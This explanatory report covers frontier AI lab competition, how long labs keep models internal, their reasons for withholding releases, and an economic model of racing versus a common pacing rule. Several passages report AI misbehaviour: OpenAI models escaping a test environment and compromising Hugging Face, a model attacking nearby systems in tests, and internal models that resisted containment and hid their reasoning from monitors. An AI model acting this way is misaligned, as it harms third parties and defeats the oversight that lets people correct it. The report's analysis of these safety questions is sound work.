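# Competition between frontier AI labs, and whether mandatory capability sharing would change what they build and release

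## What would it mean to make AI labs share their capabilities?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A lab sells access to its models and also uses them internally, often before customers can, to help build the next ones. Capability sharing means giving others access to a model, the model itself or the research findings behind it. Labs already share some capabilities by choice when they sell access to their models. A mandatory rule would remove that choice, and supporters hope it would leave labs with less to gain from racing one another.

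### The labs and their computing power

Few companies can pay for work at this level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power ("compute") equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. All five are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers, and they compete on capability with less compute.

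Labs use compute for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference, serving around a billion users, and the other half for research and training. The final training run, which produces the finished model, takes only a small part of that second half. Epoch AI found this pattern at OpenAI and at two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. Many ideas at the frontier look plausible, and a lab has to try them to learn which ones work. Much of what a frontier lab gets from its compute is therefore knowledge, and a rival that had that knowledge could skip the experiments. Safety research and testing also need compute, but Epoch AI's split does not show how much.

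OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But Epoch AI estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so other companies have chips on which they could use a shared model or method.

### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, is a useful example because the company published dates for most of the stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, the model first learned from web pages, other public and private data, and text that other models had generated. Further training then shaped it into an assistant. Early signs of unusual ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some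 assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

Anthropic's staff got an early version of the model on February 24. The company's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it. Anthropic decided against a general release. On April 7 it gave access to a small number of organizations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work.

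For six weeks, Anthropic's employees worked with a model that no customer could use. The internal-external gap is the distance between a lab's best internal model and its best public one, measured in capability or in months. It opens when staff start to use a new model, and this internal stage usually lasts weeks to months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The restricted release in April closed the gap only for Anthropic's partners. Some models don't get even a restricted release. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

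Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5 and approved organizations got Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of the same new model (Anthropic, 2026). In Fable 5, filters detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on such tasks. A lab can therefore release its newest model and still hold back some of what it can do. A rule requiring labs to share "the model" would have to specify which configuration it covers.

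A lab can also reverse a release, at least while it runs the model on its own or rented machines. On June 12 the US government put export controls on both configurations, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Service returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### A product that is also a research tool

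How a lab's staff use an internal model in the weeks before release matters more for competition than the delay itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks that shape a lab's own research: writing machine-learning code, generating training data, evaluating models, studying safety and maintaining the systems that support this work. Having AI models do these tasks is called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement if each model also helps to build a better successor.

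Labs have a clear commercial reason to automate AI research, since skilled researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labor. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that a lab able to automate this work would pull further ahead, because the company with the best model would also have the best means of making the next one.

It is less clear how far this has gone. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average (cited in Charnock and colleagues). Yet Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of compressing two years of AI progress into one, and it attributed the model's unusual gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. Both can be true, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for chips to run the experiments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei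 (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. But Anthropic rated a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, well below its human researchers and found its effect on the pace of research in line with current trends. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure, but none of these accounts puts the effect at zero.

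Anthropic sells the same model to the public. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the public model of November 2026, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The advertised uses include research loops in which the model measures a machine-learning system, tries a change and keeps what helps. A rival lab could want the model for this work, so some sales may help a competitor as well as earn Anthropic money.

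Stix and colleagues expected labs to respond by selling less of their best work. Delaney and colleagues also think that labs may hesitate to release models that speed up AI research, and they cite two early signs: Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models, and it has worked to detect distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival with ordinary access can therefore use a model both to help with research and as a source of training data.

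A lab can also restrict a model's use in research without restricting the product. In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training each frontier-advancing model and using it in research to make future models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the period absurdly short. Whatever the length, Anthropic's policy treats capabilities research as a use that a rule can restrict separately.

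### What a lab could share, with whom, when and at what price

The mildest form of capability sharing is model access. The recipient sends requests through an interface, while the lab keeps the weights and can filter requests, record them, charge for them or cut off access. A lab that hands over the weights gives up nearly all of that control. Whoever holds them can run the model without the lab's knowledge, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot take the weights back. Some developers publish weights voluntarily, and the best such models trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first part of this year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A third form is sharing research findings, which are of little use to anyone without chips and skilled staff. To a well-equipped rival, they may be worth more than model access, because they also show which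 experiments are not worth running.

The effects of sharing depend as much on who receives access as on what is shared. A rival lab can use an internal model to compete with the company that built it. An evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, can examine the same model without competing, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access like that of employees. Vetted customers fall between these two groups. For example, security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for abilities that Fable 5.2 blocks. Opening a model to the public is the broadest option, and it gives access to rivals and to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

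The timing of a sharing requirement could decide whether it affects the race between labs. If Anthropic had been required to give its rivals access to Mythos Preview from the first day of internal use, they would have had it on February 24. A requirement that began at the announcement would have given them access on April 7, six weeks after Anthropic's researchers started using it. The first day of internal use is also hard to define, because staff were using an early version while development continued. Anthropic's 14-day wait starts at a different point, the end of training.

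Another choice is the access price, which is what a rival pays to use a shared model. At Fable 5.2's rate, ten billion output tokens cost $400,000, a tiny fraction of a $50 billion compute budget. At a thousand times that rate, they would cost $400 million, and a lab could comply with a duty to offer access while selling hardly any. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 combine these choices differently. Some would open internal models to rivals or the public, and one would publish nearly all research while keeping weights private.

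### Why safety information is a different case

Labs share safety research far more readily than capabilities. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that publishing safety techniques for other companies to adopt has been part of Anthropic's strategy from the start. A lab loses little when a rival copies its method for catching a misbehaving model, and an accident elsewhere becomes less likely, but the lab loses its lead if the rival gets the model itself.

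Governments already compel some sharing of the first sort. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to tell regulators how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but neither the code nor the state laws entitle a competitor to run the model.

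However, safety and capability cannot be cleanly separated. Charnock and colleagues review what a lab might disclose about its internal models and find commercial secrets in much of it. Figures on internal compute would help outsiders judge how fast a lab is automating its research, but they would also expose its strategy and might push rivals to speed up their own automation. A description of what internal models do could reveal how a lab organizes its work, and details of safeguards could help people or models get around them. They propose that labs publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside parties under confidentiality agreements. This works because those recipients do not build competing models, so it would not work under a rule that makes rivals the recipients.

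Some safety work also requires access to a lab's systems, not just information about them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A published summary would not have revealed them. But Rein's access did not give a competing lab a research tool, so it had none of the competitive effect that a mandatory sharing rule is meant to produce.

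### Investment, releases and the pace of the frontier

A sharing rule could change how much labs invest in capability, which models they release (when, to whom and with which safeguards), and how fast the best model anywhere improves. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A lab that invests less does not necessarily slow the frontier, as some made-up numbers illustrate.

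Suppose a leader and a follower each spend 100 on research, and the leader's internal model makes its spending 50% more productive. The leader produces 150 units of research and the follower 100, for a total of 250. A rule then gives the follower the same model. Both labs expect to gain less from research, so they cut their spending by a fifth, to 80. Each now produces 120 units, and the total falls to 240. If each had cut spending by only a tenth, the total would have risen to 270, even though both labs were investing less than before. The total is the better guide to the pace of the frontier if labs build freely on each other's work. If they hardly do, the leader's own output sets the pace, and that fell in both cases, to 120 or 135.

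Mandatory sharing might lead labs to release models earlier, because a lab that must show a new model to its rivals anyway has one less reason to keep it from paying customers. The public would then get better models sooner, even if progress inside the labs had slowed.

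## What does a lab gain by releasing a model, and what by holding it back?

How much sooner labs would release models under a sharing rule depends on why they hold them back now. A rule would give labs less reason to keep a research tool from competitors, but it would do little about fear of misuse or a shortage of chips. Labs limited or delayed several strong models in 2026, usually citing safety, though in some cases commercial interests alone might have led to the same decision.

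### What a release earns

The main benefit of releasing a model is revenue from customers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its public share sale. That was slow growth for Anthropic. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when customers preferred OpenAI's models, though a summer lull may have contributed. If he is right, customers switch within months, and a lab that holds back its best model has to compete for them with its second best.

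The fear that a rival will ship first also pushes labs to release. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A lab that holds a model back for three months may therefore find that a rival has already released a similar one. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, describes a "very rapid treadmill" in which labs constantly overtake one another.

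Investors care about release dates because a lab's valuation rests on future sales. When the US government began delaying releases in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios the delays were "hugely bearish". An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

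A lab also learns things from users that its own tests miss. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had to rely on its generally available models to learn about misuse and to run its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI gave a small group early access to the hacking abilities of Astra, its strongest model of the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with that group before giving more people access.

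Either releasing a model or holding it back can help a lab recruit. A release presumably helps show researchers that the lab is at the frontier. But Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by August, when it paused some of its work. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause.

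### What a release costs

Once a model is on sale, rivals can try to distill it. Withholding the model prevents that, but rivals also advance through their own research. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best model with public weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. That figure doesn't show how much distillation helped it catch up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, forum user RogerDearnaley suspects that Chinese labs have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation much harder. If that is correct, a lab can sell a model and still protect much of its lead.

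A lab also suffers some of the harm when customers misuse its model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be held responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in line with existing law. A lab would probably also lose customers and political support if its model were used in a serious cyberattack. But most of the damage would fall on other people, so a lab that considered only its own interests would hold back less than the public might want.

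Serving customers also takes compute that researchers could use, and strong models need extra compute for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models in training and internal use takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI later added similar monitoring to Astra's public service. Withholding a model doesn't free all the compute used to serve customers, because they keep using older models.

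### When the model is also a research tool

A lab can sell a model and use it for research at the same time. Withholding the model therefore helps the lab's research position only by keeping the model from rivals and possibly by saving compute. How much keeping the model from rivals helps depends on how much it speeds up research and on what the rivals already have.

Using invented numbers, suppose a new model would earn a lab an extra $2 billion a month, so keeping it in house for 60 days would mean forgoing $4 billion. If the model makes research 5% faster, the lab gets 63 days' worth of work done while a rival without the model gets 60, a lead of three days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the lead is 60 days. But a close rival has its own internal models, and if the best of them makes its research 90% faster, the lead shrinks to six days and the lab might as well release its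 model.

As models get better at speeding up research, withholding them therefore becomes more attractive mainly to a lab that is well ahead. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that a company with exclusive access to such a model has every reason to guard it, and that some important systems may never reach the public. The lead may also be worth more than its length suggests, because it carries over to the next model.

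Anthropic appears to think this way. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a reason to give up some sales for research time.

However, the ability that makes a model worth holding back also makes it more valuable to customers. A lab could instead sell the model with some uses blocked. Anthropic already blocks hacking requests in its public model, and it could block machine-learning research in a similar way. But it would be hard to stop a rival's researchers without turning away the many paying programmers whose work looks similar.

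### Could labs sell products instead of models?

A lab can also earn money from a withheld model by selling what the model makes. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab far ahead of everyone does best by selling access at a high markup. When several labs are level, the price of access falls, and the profits go to whoever builds the best products and owns the compute to run them. A lab with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older models.

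Mills reports that some people in the industry have a similar idea for safety reasons. The top companies would keep the strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products for enterprise work, science and mathematics.

Such a product may run on the withheld model, or the lab may only have used that model to build it. If customers send questions to a science service that runs on the model, the lab still needs chips to answer them, and a rival can still train on the answers, at least within that field. The lab avoids both problems if its best model writes an accounting program that then runs on something cheaper, but the lab then has to win customers from established software companies, some of which buy its models today.

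So far labs have added products without withdrawing their models. Anthropic sells Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has put its coding tool into ChatGPT, but both companies still sell model access too. Unreleased models have produced impressive results. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But a proof does not bring in the revenue needed to fund a data center. According to Big Technology, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of hoarding the best models, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands". OpenAI gives up little by saying this while selling access is still its business.

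The main reply is that labs need sales to pay for compute, as Anthropic's finances show. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion in October and $131 billion in hand. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even if all of that went to the company, it would have $212 billion, about a quarter of its commitments. Covering the rest would take almost nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year, even if it had no other expenses. Investors can cover some of the difference, but they will want to see sales.

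This reply shows that labs must sell a great deal, but not that they must sell their newest model. Customers will pay for an older model as long as no rival offers something much better, so a lab could hold back its best work if its competitors were behind or were holding back too. With the labs as close as they were in 2026, a complete switch to products looks unwise. It would look better to a lab with a long lead, which would also have the most to gain in research.

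### How far ahead are the internal models?

Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. The gap between internal and external access was six weeks if measured to its limited release, and 15 weeks if measured to the general release of a model at that level. The public version blocks hacking, so the gap remained for that capability.

If the best American lab is three months ahead of the next, a six-week internal stage takes up half of that lead. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei adds that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Estimates of the gap in hacking ability differ, though they may not be based on the same tests or models. Axios reported around the end of June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones, while Epoch AI's October figure puts open-weight models about half a year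 behind. If the trailing labs have caught up, withholding a model does much less to protect the public.

The gap in capability between unreleased and public models is harder to measure because labs decide which results to publish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published while Astra was still unreleased, gives an unusually direct comparison. The test used 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than the public GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

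For the end of the year, the only account is Mills's report of much stronger unreleased models, which relies on unnamed sources. The mathematical proofs support the report but don't show how large the gap is between released and unreleased models. Measuring that gap in weeks can also mislead when progress speeds up, because if models improve twice as fast, the same six-week delay keeps twice as much capability from the public.

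### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Limited releases became common in 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several models that labs gave only to selected organizations, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. It found no public model that a lab delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of the year.

A lab that restricts only its customers' use of a model keeps the research benefit, so it could have almost any motive for the restriction. If it also restricts its own use, it gives up some of that benefit, and concern about safety becomes the more likely explanation.

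Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview applied mainly to customers. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, the model was the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 out of general caution about what it might do, whereas Anthropic could point to working attacks on real software. Anthropic's reason was also narrow, since it judged that catastrophic risks remained low and that the risk of new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. Its written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

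Anthropic's next steps support the safety motive. It gave access first to organizations that could repair software, then released a model of the same level to the public once it had filters for hacking requests. A lab that mainly wanted to protect a research tool would have had little reason to release it then, unless it feared that a rival was about to catch up. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the delay kept its best model from rivals and distillers for months. Testing and ordinary internal use are enough to explain the part of the delay that fell in the six weeks before April 7.

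GPT-5.6 is the easiest case to interpret, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model while the government wanted it to wait. In the second half of June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the government's first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Altman told staff that this was not OpenAI's preferred way to release models in the long term, and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The request came less than two weeks after export controls had led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing could hurt it.

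### OpenAI's partial pause on Astra

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Astra, a model still in development, had not taken part in the attack, but on August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety framework required this slowdown.

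Much of the slowdown was in OpenAI's own research. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and had stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it rated Astra "Critical", meaning the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, but to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

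The pause is the best evidence of a safety motive among the decisions of 2026. OpenAI had written down the threshold in advance, and the pause interrupted work that a lab concerned only with keeping its research lead would have continued. It also seems to have made OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI tested whether models would attack nearby systems when their assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and some of the improvement may have come from training before the pause.

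Yet a company with no interest in public safety might also have stopped to repair its systems after its models attacked another firm. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, staff were leaving, and a second incident would have been expensive. The loss from stopping was also limited, since smaller runs continued.

Days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic took a different position, saying that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause unnecessary, Axios reported. In February it had dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if a model's abilities outgrew its control. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. That may be true, but a lab that simply did not want to fall behind would make the same argument.

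### Models that staff think unsafe to release

On November 24, Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

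The report is good evidence that staff are worried, but weaker evidence of why executives withhold a model. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Internal-only use keeps a model away from criminals, but it is a strange remedy for one that nobody can control, because the model could still sabotage research or steal data inside the company. A lab that wanted to keep a research advantage, however, would choose exactly this policy. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

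### Anthropic's measures in November

On November 30, Amodei announced a set of voluntary steps. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the details:

- Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improved.
- It held back full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.
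- It moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks and could grow.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.
- It adopted the 14-day wait before research use.

The release pause has a clear safety reason, since the filters exist to stop misuse. But it costs Anthropic only sales. Its staff can still use the models that customers cannot buy, so the pause would also suit a lab that wanted to keep them for research. If the limit on internal deployment and the 14-day wait really slow Anthropic's research, they are clearer evidence that it is acting for safety.

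The wait seems to slow progress only modestly. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if it stayed in force as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Each wait has a small effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, but the delays add up because the wait applies to every new model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

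The training delay sounds larger but may matter less. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Amodei expects other research done in the meantime to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the chips for later stages of training anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published rules that out. The staff moves are harder to explain this way, because experienced researchers are scarce and the first group moved indefinitely.

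Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay also combine safety and commercial motives. It wants time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Stolen weights could end up with people who would misuse them. They would also give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable asset, which even a company that cared only about profit would want to prevent. Anthropic's legal form combines the motives too. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the good of the people it affects and its public purpose, according to its *S-1*.

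The measures went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

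## How much faster do competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule?

The labs that slowed some of their work in 2026 also said they could not go much further alone. In the September essay, Amodei listed three steps, each requiring different parties to act. Anthropic could let in outside evaluators by itself. Limiting the rate of progress would require frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step was a deal with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

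Two months earlier, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the text. The signers write that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By that evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. xAI, SpaceX's AI lab, was notably absent.

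In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare.

A company under public pressure has a reason to blame its rivals, so these statements are weak evidence of what the labs would do under a common rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who points out that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The statements also don't show how much rivalry speeds up development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to estimate this effect.

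### A patent race with a shared danger

Economists have studied a similar contest, the patent race, since around 1980. Several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it gets the patent. Suppose two firms each have an even chance at a patent worth $100 million, and one can raise its chance to 65% by spending another $10 million. The spending is worthwhile for that firm because it raises its expected winnings by $15 million. But the other firm's chance falls by the same 15 percentage points. If the other firm also spends $10 million, both are back at 50% and each is $10 million poorer. The two firms would have done better to agree on a slower pace, although the public may benefit from getting the invention sooner.

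A catastrophe at one AI lab could ruin all the others, a danger that is missing from the patent race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the race and this danger in one model. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with the first AI model able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

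Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, and four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of research. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)) months,

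where x is the research share in percent. At 50% that comes to 18 months. Halving the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a lab that goes slower has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

The catastrophe in the model is a disastrous failure or loss of control over AI. Its monthly risk rises with how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, and falls as labs learn more about safety. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the risk at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. If labs slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each dangerous stage, but they also spend longer there.

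Gan sums the monthly risks to get a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes this probability is 75% at full speed, so H is 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months.

The "value of a month", V, is how much H falls if development takes one month longer. At a 50% research share, V is 0.083, so if every lab took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. V is smaller when labs are already going slowly, because they have removed most of the hazard.

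Finally, one lab wins a commercial prize on top of the value that every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards being early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

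### When is a month's delay worth it?

If one of three evenly matched labs does more research and finishes a month sooner, it gains in two ways. It gets its payoff earlier, which is worth 0.25%, the monthly discount rate (r). It also becomes more likely to win the prize, by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the value at stake in the industry (π = 0.5), so the better odds raise the lab's expected payoff by 2.5%. For N labs, this second gain is κ(N−1)π/N.

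The cost is extra danger. Each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so by finishing a month sooner it adds V/N. The lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, it is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month.

A common rule changes every lab's speed at once, so no lab gains a lead and the prize no longer affects the decision. The labs together also bear all the hazard that their speed adds. They should accept a month's delay whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as labs under a common rule would.

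Part of the difference arises because a catastrophe at one lab would destroy the stakes of all three, but the lab choosing its speed counts only its own loss. This hazard externality raises the hurdle from r to Nr. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5%.

The same arithmetic shows why a voluntary pledge would not hold. At the common pace, V has fallen to 0.25%. A single lab that broke away to finish a month sooner would gain 2.75% of its payoff and lose about 0.08% to the added danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position in much the same way. But labs in Gan's model choose their speed once and cannot react to one another later, so the model leaves out strategies like Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do.

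### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These are Gan's results for several versions of the race:

| Scenario | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
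| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

On these numbers, racing labs go almost four times as fast as they would under the common rule that suits them best. But that rule would nearly stop capability research, so most progress would come from growth in compute. Proposed limits are much looser. The main example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* requires labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capabilities. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5% on research would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 40%, even without the extra safety work.

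Amodei proposes a common rule that would legally require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are far shorter than the 51 months between Gan's two extremes.

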